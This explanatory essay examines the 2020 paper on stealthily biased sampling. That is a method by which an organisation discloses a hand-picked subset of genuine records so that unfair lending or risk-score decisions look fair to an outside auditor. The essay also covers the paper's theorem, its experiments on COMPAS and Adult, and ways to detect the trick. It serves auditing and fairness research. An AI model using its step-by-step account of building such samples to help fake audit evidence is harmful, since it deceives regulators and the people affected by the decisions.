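# "Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling" (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2020) and what it means for fairness audits

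## The problem: a company that chooses its own evidence of fairness

A fairness audit checks whether an organisation's decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, depend on a sensitive attribute, meaning a feature such as sex or race that should not affect them. An outside auditor may have only the records that the organisation chooses to publish. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2020) present an algorithm that an organisation could use to pick records that make its unfair decisions look fair. They argue from a theorem and from experiments that an auditor using standard statistical checks has little chance of detecting this.

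*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* is by Kazuto Fukuchi of the University of Tsukuba and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, Satoshi Hara of Osaka University, and Takanori Maehara of RIKEN. They first posted it in January 2019 as *Pretending Fair Decisions via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, changed the title that November, and published it in the proceedings of AAAI 2020, an artificial intelligence conference, in a track on AI for social impact. Under the earlier title, they wrote that a subset of the data "cannot be used as an evidence" of fair decisions (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019). In the published abstract, they call the fraud "difficult to detect". The milder wording fits the work better, since the experiments tested the method against particular tests at particular sample sizes. In *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, Yamamoto and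 Hara (2025) addressed the slow running time that had confined the method to small datasets.

Around the same time, Hara co-wrote a paper on a related problem, *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019). It considers a company that must explain its model to an auditor, when outsiders can't see how the model works. A program searches for short lists of if-then rules that agree with the model in most cases but treat the two groups more equally. The company then picks a list it likes and presents it as an account of how the model decides. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such misleading explanations also hold up on new cases and carry over to other models.

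An auditor who can run the model could in principle expose a fairwashed explanation as false by finding cases where the explanation's rules and the model disagree. A hand-picked sample contains no such disagreement, because every published record is genuine. The company's only false claim is that it drew the records at random.

### What a company can publish

*Discrete Optimization Unit*, Maehara's short Japanese presentation from 2020 on his RIKEN group's work, helps explain why anyone would rely on a sample. Maehara starts from the principle that a company's evidence does not show that its decisions are fair if a company with unfair decisions could produce the same evidence. He then goes through what a company might publish and asks how it could lie in each case.

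The easiest option for the company is to publish only the fairness figure, for instance that approval rates for men and women differ by one percentage point. Outsiders cannot recompute the figure, so the company could just as easily publish a false one.

At the other extreme, the company could release the model itself, or every input together with every decision, so that anyone could calculate the figure. But the inputs are personal data, and Maehara lists privacy as one of many obstacles. Fukuchi and colleagues also cite the size of the data, and a lender would have commercial reasons to keep its model secret.

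Publishing a sample seems a sensible compromise because it exposes fewer people and still lets anyone compute the fairness figure. Statistical theory also limits how far the sample's figure is likely to stray from the true one, but only if the sample is drawn at random, and the company does the drawing. Maehara remarks that similar things are common in practice, such as bringing forward a few representative people. He names no case, though, and a handful of representatives is much weaker evidence than a few hundred records, so we can't infer much from his remark about how often companies publish samples like those in the paper.

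### A lender with a gap of 0.2

The paper's own example is a lender. Applicants belong to one of two equally large groups, 0 and 1, and incomes in both groups spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Write *s* for the applicant's group. The lender grants a loan if

income + 0.2*s* > 0.5.

Members of group 0 therefore need an income above 0.5 to get a loan, and half of them qualify. Members of group 1 need an income above only 0.3, so 70% of them qualify. In each group, 20% of people have incomes between 0.3 and 0.5, and they get loans only if they are in group 1.

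Fukuchi and colleagues measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. Here the gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and a gap of zero would count as fair. Demographic parity is one of several definitions of fairness, and it doesn't account for whether the groups differ in ways that might justify different rates. In this example, both groups have the same income distribution, so the whole gap comes from the bonus of 0.2 that the lender gives to group 1.

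Suppose the lender has 1,000 records and publishes 200 of them. The table shows the numbers expected from a random draw and those in a sample the lender has arranged to look fair.

| | All 1,000 records | Honest sample of 200 | Faked sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, approved | 350 | 70 | 60 |
| Group 1, refused | 150 | 30 | 40 |
| Group 0, approved | 250 | 50 | 60 |
| Group 0, refused | 250 | 50 | 40 |

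The honest sample would not show exactly 70 and 50, because with about 100 people in each group, chance alone moves the measured gap by up to about 0.13 in either direction in 95 samples out of 100. But only about two honest samples in a thousand would show group 0 doing as well as group 1 or better. So if an auditor could be sure that the draw was random, a published sample with 60 approvals in each group would be strong evidence that the lender did not have a gap this large.

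Like the honest sample, the faked sample has 100 people from each group, and 120 of its 200 people get a loan. It would therefore match a published figure for the lender's overall approval rate. Only separate approval rates for each group would contradict it.

### Who knows what

The decision-maker, here the lender, holds the full dataset, which includes every applicant's income, group and loan decision. It can choose which records to disclose in the sample, but it cannot alter or invent records. This makes the fraud safer for the lender and harder for the auditor to detect. An applicant who read a forged record of herself could expose it, but she would have no reason to object to a true one.

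The detector is an outsider who checks whether the lender chose the records honestly. She sees the disclosed sample, including its loan decisions, and finds a parity gap of zero. She does not see the 800 records the lender held back or know the lending rule. For comparison, Fukuchi and colleagues give her a reference sample of 200 independent records from the same population, which she might assemble from public data or collect herself. These records contain incomes and groups but no loan decisions, because the lender has not disclosed the rule that would produce them.

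That last assumption matters because if the detector had decisions for her own 200 people, she could compute the parity gap directly and ignore the lender's sample. Without them, she can compare only the kinds of people in the two samples, checking whether their incomes look alike overall and within each group. She can't use the decisions in the disclosed sample for this comparison because she has none of her own to compare them with.

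The auditor in this example has an easier task than a real one in one respect. She knows that the lender's rule uses only income and group membership, so she knows to examine income. A real auditor would have to guess which of many features to examine.

For their theorem, Fukuchi and colleagues use a game from cryptography to define what counts as catching the lender. Someone flips a fair coin. The lender publishes a biased sample if it lands heads and an honest one if it lands tails, and the detector has to say which she has received. Her "advantage" is the distance between her chance of being right and one half. If she is right 60% of the time, her advantage is 0.1, and if she can only guess, it is zero.

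In the lender experiment, the detector runs a statistical test of whether the disclosed sample and the reference sample come from the same distribution, and she raises the alarm if the test rejects this at the 5% level. She will therefore accuse about one honest lender in twenty. If the test also rejects a cheating lender's samples about 5% of the time, she is detecting cheating no better than chance.

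By either criterion, she has to show only that the selection was not random. She does not have to show that the decisions were unfair, and a successful test would not measure the size of the true gap.

### Measuring the difference between two samples

The test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Each sample has a cumulative curve, which shows the share of people who earn each income or less and rises from 0 to 1. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 45% of one sample and 60% of the other have incomes of 0.5 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other income, the statistic is 0.15.

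Whether 0.15 is suspicious depends on the number of records. For two samples of 200, the test rejects at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds about 0.136, so the detector would flag the difference. For two samples of 100, roughly what she has when she looks at one group at a time, the threshold is about 0.19, so she would attribute the same difference to chance.

The lender's algorithm uses another measure, the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth spread along the income scale, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. If two samples are identical except that a tenth of the people have an income of 0.49 in one and 0.51 in the other, the distance is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. If those incomes are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

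The KS statistic is 0.1 in both cases because it depends on how many people have moved past a point on the scale, not on how far they moved. One sample can therefore be more distorted than another by one measure and much less distorted by the other. This matters because, in the paper's lender example, the lender minimises the Wasserstein distance while the detector uses the KS test.

### Case-control sampling, the simplest fake

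A lender could produce the faked numbers in the table without an elaborate algorithm. It could sort its records into the four combinations of group and decision, then draw 60, 40, 60 and 40 at random from the four piles. This is called case-control sampling, a term from medical research, where investigators gather set numbers of people with and without a disease.

Maehara illustrates the problem with an entrance examination that 100 men and 10 women pass. The school publishes a sample with equal numbers of men and women among those who passed and among those who failed, say ten people in each of the four groups. Half of the men and half of the women in the sample passed, so the parity gap is zero.

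The gap in the published sample would be zero whatever the school had done. Whether the examination met demographic parity depends on how many men and women sat it, as well as on the 100 men and 10 women who passed. If 500 of each sat it, the pass rates were 20% and 2%, a gap of 0.18. If 1,000 men and 100 women sat it, both rates were 10% and there was no gap. The published sample would look the same in either case, so by Maehara's own standard it explains nothing.

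He points out that this version of the fraud is easy to expose because the sample is so far from the real distribution. If 1,000 men and 100 women sat the examination, a half-female sample would be plainly wrong when checked against the applicant statistics. Enrolment statistics are even more damaging, because if those who passed went on to enrol, the school's intake has about ten men for every woman, while the published sample has equal numbers of men and women among those who passed.

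Enrolment figures work so well because they show the decisions broken down by sex. The detector has no such figures in the lender's case, because nobody outside the lender knows how many members of each group received loans. A count of applicants by group would not help her either, because the lender has kept the two groups at their true shares.

She can still find evidence of the bias in the incomes. Everyone the lender refuses in group 1 has an income of 0.3 or less, so raising that group's refusals from 30 to 40 has put too many of its poor people into the sample, while too few have been included from group 0. Case-control sampling doesn't limit these side effects, because it draws at random within each pile. Stealthily biased sampling keeps the same four quotas but also chooses which records fill them, to keep the whole sample as close as possible to the full data in Wasserstein distance.

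## The theory: how the sample is chosen and what trace it must leave

### Choosing the weights

Stealthily biased sampling gives each record a weight, which is its chance of appearing in the disclosed sample. An honest decision-maker who discloses K of N records gives every record the same weight, K/N, which is 0.2 for the lender's sample of 200 from 1,000 records. A dishonest lender shifts weight between records until the sample's expected makeup matches its quotas of 60 approvals and 40 refusals per group. Among the weights that meet these quotas, Fukuchi and colleagues choose those with the smallest Wasserstein distance from the honest ones.

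Write μᵢ for the new weight of record i, d(i, j) for the distance between the features of records i and j, and πᵢⱼ for the amount of weight that record i takes over from record j. The problem is then to minimise the sum of d(i, j) × πᵢⱼ over all pairs, subject to these conditions:

- each record j gives up exactly its honest weight (the sum of πᵢⱼ over i is K/N), some or all of which it may keep for itself;
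- each record i ends up with weight μᵢ (the sum of πᵢⱼ over j), which cannot exceed 1 because a record can appear only once;
- the weights in each combination of group and decision add up to its quota.

The distances are known numbers and the unknowns are never multiplied together, so this is a linear programme. Standard methods find its true optimum, so the lender gets the least distorted sample its quotas allow, as measured by this distance. The method also works for a numerical sensitive attribute such as height, if the quotas are replaced by a condition that the average height be nearly the same among people approved and people refused.

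With 1,000 records there are a million pairs, and general-purpose methods are slow. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore recast the problem as minimum-cost flow, the task of sending a quantity through a network at the lowest total cost. In the lender's network, 200 units leave a source and pass through four junctions, one for each combination of group and decision. Each junction's capacity is its quota. Each junction feeds its own records, and each record can carry at most one unit. From there the flow can go to any of 1,000 receiving points, again one per record, at a cost per unit equal to the distance between the two records. Each receiving point passes on 0.2 units. A record's new weight is the flow through it on the sending side.

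The number of pipes grows as N², and with the flow algorithm that Fukuchi and colleagues cite, the running time grows roughly as N to the power 2.5, so doubling the number of records multiplies the time by almost six. They actually used an older method, which took a few seconds for a few thousand records but was too slow to be practical at around 10,000. For larger datasets, they solved the problem on random subsets of a few thousand records and averaged the weights.

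Theorists have since found faster algorithms. Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, gave one whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of pipes, or about N² here. Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak (2026), in *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs*, reached about the same speed for dense networks like this one by a different method. The 2022 algorithm had no practical implementation until *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow* (2026). But a lender doesn't have to wait for faster flow solvers, because Yamamoto and Hara replaced the distance with one that takes nearly linear time per update. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a dataset is too large to manipulate.

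### The trace in the lender's incomes

The set-up of Fukuchi and colleagues' lender example limits how small the distortion can be, though they don't calculate the limit. The lender refuses members of group 1 with incomes of 0.3 or less. They make up 30% of the group, but the quotas require them to make up 40% of its disclosed records. The cumulative curve of the disclosed sample is therefore 0.1 too high at an income of 0.3, whichever records the lender picks. In group 0, the curve is 0.1 too low at an income of 0.5. Apart from chance variation, the KS gap within each group is at least 0.1.

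The lender cannot improve on this by aiming for a different approval rate. The true rates are 70% and 50%, so any common rate other than 60% would shrink the trace in one group and enlarge it in the other. More generally, if a rule depends only on features that the detector can see, hiding a parity gap completely means changing the make-up of at least one group by half the gap or more. Hiding only part of the gap leaves a smaller trace. If the lender disclosed rates of 65% and 55%, the trace would be only 0.05, and an auditor could easily attribute the remaining gap of 0.1 to chance in a sample of 200.

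The choice of records does affect the Wasserstein distance. For a single feature such as income, this distance is the area between the two cumulative curves, a standard formula that Pagès and Panloup (2026) use in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*. Under case-control sampling, the gap between the curves for group 1 grows steadily from zero at the lowest income to 0.1 at an income of 0.3, then shrinks steadily to zero at the highest. Plotted against income, the gap forms a triangle with base 1 and height 0.1, so the distance is 0.05.

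In the best selection, the lender leaves out everyone in group 1 with an income between 0.3 and 0.4 and replaces them with people whose incomes are just below 0.3. No weight can exceed 1, five times the honest weight, so the replacements have to come from incomes between 0.275 and 0.3. The triangle still has height 0.1, but its base is now 0.125, so its area is 0.00625, an eighth of the case-control figure. The table gives the expected numbers for group 1.

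| Income in group 1 | Records held | Honest sample | Case-control sample | Least Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.275 | 137.5 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 27.5 |
| 0.275 to 0.3 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 50 | 10 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Above 0.4 | 300 | 60 | 51.4 | 60 |
| KS gap | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein distance | | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00625 |

Distance in these figures is the difference in income. Fukuchi and colleagues squared the difference in their experiments, which changes the value of the minimum but not the records that achieve it.

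The best selection also helps the lender by hiding its double standard within the published records. A case-control sample would contain about 17 members of group 1 with incomes between 0.3 and 0.5, all approved, and about 16 members of group 0 in the same range, all refused. An auditor who sorted those records by income would see the double standard without a reference sample. In the best selection, group 1 has nobody between 0.3 and 0.4, and group 0, by the same reasoning, has nobody between 0.4 and 0.5. Every remaining record therefore fits a single rule that approves anyone with an income above 0.4.

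But the empty stretches are themselves evidence. An honest sample would include about ten members of group 1 with incomes between 0.3 and 0.4. Only about three in a thousand honest samples of 100 people would have an empty stretch that wide anywhere on the scale. A detector who looked for empty stretches could catch this lender even in a small sample, whereas the KS test is poor at detecting a shortage next to an equal surplus. The lender could fill the empty stretch by spreading the omissions over more incomes, but that would increase the Wasserstein distance and might leave some telltale records. With many features instead of one, empty stretches would be much harder to find.

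All of this depends on checking each group separately. In the paper's general formulation, group membership is one of the features, so replacing a member of one group with a member of the other adds to the distance. If the lender's distance ignored group membership, the surplus of poor people in group 1 could cancel the shortage in group 0, leaving the income distribution of the two groups combined unchanged while the gaps of 0.1 within the groups remained.

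### Decisions with a random or hidden part

The minimum trace exists because income and group together determine the lender's decision. To change the share of people refused, the lender has to change whose incomes appear. In an appendix, Fukuchi and colleagues consider a lender who instead approves each applicant with probability

income + 0.2*s*,

where *s* is again 0 or 1 for the applicant's group. At an income of 0.5, half of group 0 and 70% of group 1 get loans. They put the parity gap at 0.2, though it is really 0.18, because a probability can't go above 1 for the richest members of group 1.

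This lender has both approved and refused applicants at almost every income. In its sample, it can replace an approved member of group 1 with a refused member who has nearly the same income, which lowers the group's approval rate without changing its income distribution. If the lender has enough records, a test that uses only incomes and groups will flag this sample no more often than an honest one, whatever the sample size.

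With weights of at most five times the honest ones, the lender could show the same approval rate for both groups, anywhere from 30% to 90%, without changing the distribution of incomes in either group. The paper doesn't give this range, but it agrees well with the paper's simulation, where the KS tests had low rejection rates for targets between about 25% and 95%. With the deterministic rule, 60% was the only safe target. Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that random decisions make it easier for a decision-maker to fake fairness.

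Few lenders would decide loans at random, but a rule can also look random to an outsider if it depends on a feature the lender doesn't publish, such as a credit score. Two applicants with the same published features can then receive different decisions, and the lender can choose between them as freely as if the rule were random. This is probably the more common situation, since the decision-maker usually decides which features to disclose. The minimum trace therefore protects an auditor only when the published records contain everything the rule depends on.

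A reference sample that included decisions would still reveal the bias. In group 1, for example, about 68% of people in the reference sample would have loans, compared with 60% in the disclosed sample. The two samples would match on income and group but have different approval rates at a given income.

### Theorem 4 and its distance

Fukuchi and colleagues argue mathematically that stealthily biased sampling is hard to detect. Their Theorem 4 concerns an "ideal" detector who knows the true distribution of the features exactly and applies the KS test to the disclosed sample. The theorem sets an upper limit on her advantage in the coin-flipping game.

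The theorem assumes that the population is not too concentrated. For a single feature such as income, this means that any interval stretching a distance ε to either side of a point contains at most a share ε/C of the population, for some constant C. When incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, C is 1/2. Provided the test's threshold is at least C/(2K), the theorem states that

advantage ≤ K × W/C + 4 × K! × ((1 + TV)/K)ᴷ.

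Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the honest and biased distributions over whole samples of K records. TV is the share of people who would have to move between combinations of group and decision to turn the true proportions into the lender's quotas. The second term soon becomes negligible as K grows. In the conference version, Fukuchi and colleagues therefore take the theorem to mean that their method, by minimising the Wasserstein distance, also minimises the ceiling on the advantage, so the ideal detector will find the fraud difficult to spot. A realistic detector, who knows less, would find it harder still.

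This last step goes beyond the theorem. The theorem's detector has ideal knowledge but can use only the KS test, so a detector who knows less but has a better test might do better. For example, she might notice the empty stretches in the lender's incomes.

The theorem's measure of distance between two samples has a more basic problem. Both the preprint and the conference version define it as the smallest difference between records in the same position, the minimum over i of d(xᵢ, xᵢ′). Two samples of 10,000 people therefore count as identical even if only one pair of these records matches.

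The theory behind the proof requires a metric, and a distance of this kind isn't one. In a metric, the distance between two samples can't exceed the total distance of going through a third. But among the two-income samples (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first is at distance zero from the second, and the second is at distance zero from the third, while the first and third are at distance 1. This matters because the proof replaces the test's yes-or-no verdict with a smoothed version that must not change faster than the distance between samples. Under the printed distance, any sample can be reached from any other in two steps of length zero, so a function that obeyed this limit would have to take the same value on every sample.

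The lender example shows that the theorem as printed is false, not just badly proved. Suppose the lender discloses K = 10,000 members of group 1, 40% of them refused, and the detector raises the alarm if the KS statistic exceeds 0.05. By a standard bound, the chance that a random sample's cumulative curve strays more than *t* from the true curve is at most 2e^(−2K*t*²), which is 2e^(−50) for *t* = 0.05. An honest sample will almost never trigger the alarm. A biased sample comes from a distribution whose curve is 0.1 away from the true one, so the sample would have to stray at least 0.05 from that distribution's curve to escape detection, and the same bound applies. The detector's chance of error is below 10⁻²¹, and its advantage is almost 0.5, the highest possible.

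The honest and biased income distributions differ in only a tenth of their mass, so each honest draw can be paired with a biased draw that is identical to it with probability 0.9. The printed distance between the samples is above zero only if all 10,000 pairs fail to match, which has probability 0.1 to the power 10,000. W is therefore at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the first term of the printed ceiling is at most 20,000 times that. The second term, with TV = 0.1, is about 10⁻³⁹²⁶. The theorem therefore implies that a detector who is almost never wrong has an advantage of practically zero.

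The minimum may have been a mistake for some other distance, but the obvious replacements wouldn't fix the argument. If the distance between samples were the average, sum or maximum of the differences between paired records, W would be at least 0.00625, the lowest value the lender can achieve for one record. With 100 members of group 1 in the disclosed sample, the first term would be at least 100 × 0.00625/0.5 = 1.25. An advantage can never exceed 0.5, so the ceiling would be too high to give the lender any assurance. AAAI's publication record for the paper by Fukuchi and colleagues shows no correction.

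### A weaker inequality that holds

There is a sound link between the two distances. Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, a survey of techniques for approximating distributions, proves that

KS gap ≤ √(2 × maximum density × Wasserstein distance).

The KS gap compares the shares of people at or below a cut-off, which is the same as comparing average scores when those people score 1 and everyone else scores 0. Ross replaces the abrupt step between 1 and 0 with a ramp of width ε. Because the ramp's steepness is 1/ε, moving from one distribution to the other changes the average score by at most the Wasserstein distance divided by ε. Replacing the step adds an error of at most ε/2 times the maximum density of one of the two distributions, here the honest one. A narrower ramp reduces this error but increases the Wasserstein term, and choosing the ε that minimises their sum gives the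 square root.

Gaunt and Li (2022) note in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* that the inequality usually overstates the KS gap. For the lender's best selection, however, it is close. The density of incomes in group 1 is 1, so the upper bound is √(2 × 0.00625), or about 0.112, and the actual gap is 0.1. Case-control sampling has the same gap but a bound of 0.316. Minimising the Wasserstein distance has therefore greatly lowered the bound but left the KS gap unchanged.

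The inequality also requires a bounded density, which real incomes may lack. Pagès and Panloup give the example of a distribution concentrated at a single point. Moving half of it slightly to one side produces a KS gap of one half, even though the Wasserstein distance can be arbitrarily small. Similarly, if many applicants reported the same round income, a small shift in the reported incomes could produce a large KS gap.

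A small Wasserstein distance limits the KS gap, and a small KS gap is hard to detect in a small sample. With 100 members of group 1 in both the disclosed and the reference sample, the lender's gap is well below the KS threshold of about 0.19. With about 370 in each, the threshold falls to 0.1, and as the samples grow further, the test becomes almost certain to catch a lender whose decisions depend only on income and group.

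## The paper's experiments: a simulated lender, COMPAS and Adult

Fukuchi and colleagues tested their method on the simulated lender and on two real datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of census records. Each time they compared it with case-control sampling and repeated the experiment 100 times.

### The simulated lender

In each repetition, the detector ran three KS tests comparing incomes in the lender's 200 disclosed records with incomes in her own 200. One test used all the records, one used only group 0, and one used only group 1.

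With a target of 60% approvals in both groups, the measured parity gap fell from 0.2 to less than 0.1. Some gap remained because the quotas fix only the expected number of records of each kind. Each test rejected about 5% of the stealthily biased samples, the same rate as for honest samples. Case-control sampling hid the gap equally well, but the tests within groups rejected its samples more often.

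Both methods leave a KS gap of 0.1 within each group, so the difference in rejections comes from how much of the income scale has a large gap. Under case-control sampling, the gap is more than half its full size across half the scale, and chance can push it over the threshold at any of those incomes. In the selection with the smallest Wasserstein distance, the gap is more than half its full size across only about a sixteenth of the scale.

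An auditor who compared everyone's incomes at once, without also testing within each group, would usually miss even the crude fake. The surplus of poor people in group 1 offsets the shortage in group 0, so the gap is only 0.02 under case-control sampling and 0.05 in the best selection, both below the detection threshold of about 0.136.

In their main text, Fukuchi and colleagues report low rejection rates across a wide range of targets, but in an appendix they call 60% the only safe choice. A target of 50% or 70% would leave one group unchanged and shift the other by the full gap of 0.2, just above the KS threshold of about 0.19. The test would then catch the lender at least half the time.

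The 5% rejection rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 repetitions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, so the detector might do slightly better than chance. But an auditor who ran all three tests and acted on any rejection would accuse around one honest lender in ten.

Fukuchi and colleagues let the detector concentrate on income because, in preliminary trials, tests that compared all the features at once had very little power. Adding one, four or nine irrelevant features to the applicants' records made little difference to the results.

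Her lack of loan decisions matters far more. If she had them, she would find a significant parity gap among her own 200 applicants more than 80% of the time.

The lender with random decisions approves about 59% of applicants, but it could pass the tests with target approval rates from 25% to 95%. It could therefore publish a sample in which 90% of both groups got loans. An auditor who knew the overall approval rate would see the problem immediately, but one who compared only incomes and groups would not.

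### How the result depends on sample size

The lender with the fixed rule avoids detection only because the samples are small. The table gives the threshold when both samples have the same number of people from group 1, and the chance that the gap at an income of 0.3 exceeds that threshold.

| People from group 1 in each sample | KS threshold | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 2% |
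| 200 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 370 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 99.7% |

These figures assume that the disclosed sample meets its quotas exactly, so only the reference sample varies by chance. They slightly understate the lender's risk of detection, because the test can also reject because of a difference at another income. The test on group 0 gives the detector another chance to catch the lender. With 1,000 people per group in each sample, the lender would almost never pass both tests.

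A lender with 10,000 applicants could publish 2,000 records, but it has a reason to publish fewer. If it discloses only 100 people per group, the threshold stays at about 0.136 however many records the detector collects, and a gap of 0.1 still passes. Even a detector who knew the true income distribution would need about 185 disclosed records per group before the threshold fell to 0.1. An auditor should therefore set a minimum size for the disclosed sample and build her own large reference sample.

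### COMPAS

COMPAS is commercial software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The data come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Fukuchi and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who knows the scores are biased and publishes a favourable subset to hide the bias. They don't accuse anyone of doing this, and the full data were public.

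In the COMPAS experiment, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara used 5,278 records, each with eight features, covering 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. They counted a score of 5 or more (medium or high) as the positive decision, although it is unfavourable to the defendant. In each repetition, they set aside 1,278 records at random as the reference sample and selected 2,000 of the other 4,000 for disclosure.

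Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a fairness software library, reports that 57.6% of Black and 33.1% of white defendants in the same set have a medium or high score, a starting parity gap of 0.245. Stealthily biased sampling greatly reduced the gap. At a target of 60%, the Wasserstein distance between the disclosed and reference samples matched that of honest random samples, while case-control samples were farther from the reference sample.

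The 60% target is higher than either group's true rate, so the selection has to be drastic. The table shows the numbers this target implies if the sample keeps the two groups in their true proportions.

| | Records held | Honest sample | Sample with 60% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, medium or high score | 527 | 264 | 478 |
| White, low score | 1,066 | 533 | 319 |
| Black, medium or high score | 1,386 | 693 | 722 |
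| Black, low score | 1,020 | 510 | 481 |

The decision-maker would have to publish 91% of the white defendants with medium or high scores but only 30% of those with low scores. The overall share of medium and high scores in the published sample would also differ from the 48% in the full data. A random sample of 2,000 would rarely differ from 48% by more than about two percentage points, so an auditor who knew the full-data figure would reject the published sample immediately.

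Such a large change could leave little trace in the features because those features probably don't determine the score. The software works from a questionnaire that defendants answer when booked into jail, and two people with similar published features can answer differently. The decision-maker can then swap defendants with similar features, as the lender with random decisions swaps applicants.

Fukuchi and colleagues tested only demographic parity, while ProPublica was mainly concerned with unequal error rates. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants had medium or high scores. Unequal scores alone are weaker evidence of unfairness because the groups' recorded reoffending rates also differ, at 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in Responsibly's data.

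Faking parity could also hide the difference in error rates. In the 5,278 records, 42% of Black and 22% of white defendants who did not reoffend had medium or high scores. If the decision-maker met the 60% target by case-control sampling, the expected figures would be about 45% and 46%. An auditor who checked both parity and error rates would find nothing wrong.

But about 47% of the white defendants in the sample would then be reoffenders, instead of 39%. With roughly 800 white defendants, a difference that large would almost never occur by chance. Stealthily biased sampling could reduce this difference if the decision-maker included reoffending among the features to match. It would therefore help auditors to check outcomes that the decision-maker may not have thought to match.

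### Adult

The Adult dataset has 48,842 census records and shows whether each person has a high income. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women do, a gap of 20 percentage points. Fukuchi and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 records to predict who had a high income, then treated its predictions for another 20,000 people as the decisions. They disclosed 2,000 of those 20,000 records and gave the detector the other 18,842 records in the dataset as a reference sample.

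They ran the experiment with logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the features, and with a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. To reduce the running time, they averaged the weights from 30 random subsets of 4,000 records. With both classifiers, the results resembled those for COMPAS. The parity gap shrank, and the disclosed sample stayed closer to the reference sample than it did with case-control sampling.

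In the Adult experiment, the features given to the classifier fully determine each decision, which is not true of COMPAS scores. If the classifier's parity gap is about 0.2, as in the underlying data, hiding it completely requires changing the make-up of the men or the women by at least 0.1. That is a large change for samples of this size, since the KS threshold would be about 0.064 even for a group that made up only a quarter of each sample.

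A detector who could run the KS test on the classifier's own scores would therefore very probably catch the fraud. But she doesn't have the classifier, so she would need to find a combination of features that behaves like its score. The experiment does not show whether she could do that from the 2,000 disclosed decisions.

### A detector who measures what the decision-maker minimised

For COMPAS and Adult, the detector uses only the Wasserstein distance between the disclosed sample and her own. Fukuchi and colleagues compare the average and spread of this distance with those for honest samples, but they don't set a threshold for flagging a sample as biased or report how often she would be right.

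This favours the decision-maker, who chose the records to minimise almost the same quantity. The selection minimises the distance to the full dataset, and the reference sample comes from the same population, so the method should produce a small distance if it works. The results are good evidence that the method beats case-control sampling on this measure, but much weaker evidence that a detector using another measure would fail.

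The Wasserstein distance also becomes less useful as the number of features grows. With eight features, even two unbiased samples contain few close matches, so they are some distance apart, and the small extra distance that bias adds is hard to notice. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) describes an earlier test based on this distance that quickly loses accuracy as features are added.

Fukuchi and colleagues chose the distance because they found multi-dimensional tests too weak, but the power of such tests varies a lot. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) compares many of them on simulated data. One, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how similar records are within and between the samples. With five features, it detected differences 82% of the time on average, versus 54% for the KS test.

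That makes maximum mean discrepancy worth trying, but it might still fail here, because a test that is good at finding ordinary differences may do badly against a sample chosen to be as similar as possible to the real data. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* also cites theoretical work on the limited power of tests of this type when there are many features.

A simpler option would be to run the KS test on one feature at a time within each group. For white defendants in the COMPAS experiment, the disclosed sample would have about 800 records and the reference sample about 500. The threshold would be about 0.08, or just under 0.1 after correcting for testing eight features. Age would be a natural first feature to test, since ProPublica found it the strongest predictor of a higher score. Fukuchi and colleagues report Wasserstein distances within each racial group but no tests of this kind.

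In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), by contrast, a supervisory authority can demand the full dataset and test the decisions themselves within each group.

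## Later tests and remedies: what auditors can do with better access

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) and *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) both cite Fukuchi and colleagues as the example of cheating an audit with a biased sample. The 2025 paper groups their method with misleading explanations and doctored answers to an auditor's queries.

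Hara has co-written two follow-ups. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues applied a similar selection method to reports of which features drove a model's decisions, and cut the apparent influence of the sensitive attribute by up to 90%. Yamamoto and Hara developed a version of the original method that they found was about ten times as fast on large datasets and produced equally good fakes.

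### A supervisor who holds the full data

In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Valentin Lafargue and colleagues consider a supervisor, such as a banking regulator, who can calculate the true fairness figure from the full data. The supervisor tests the disclosed sample to find out whether the company tried to deceive its auditor.

They measure fairness by the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of the two groups' rates of positive decisions divided by the higher. For the lender, it is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, which is below a common legal threshold of 0.8.

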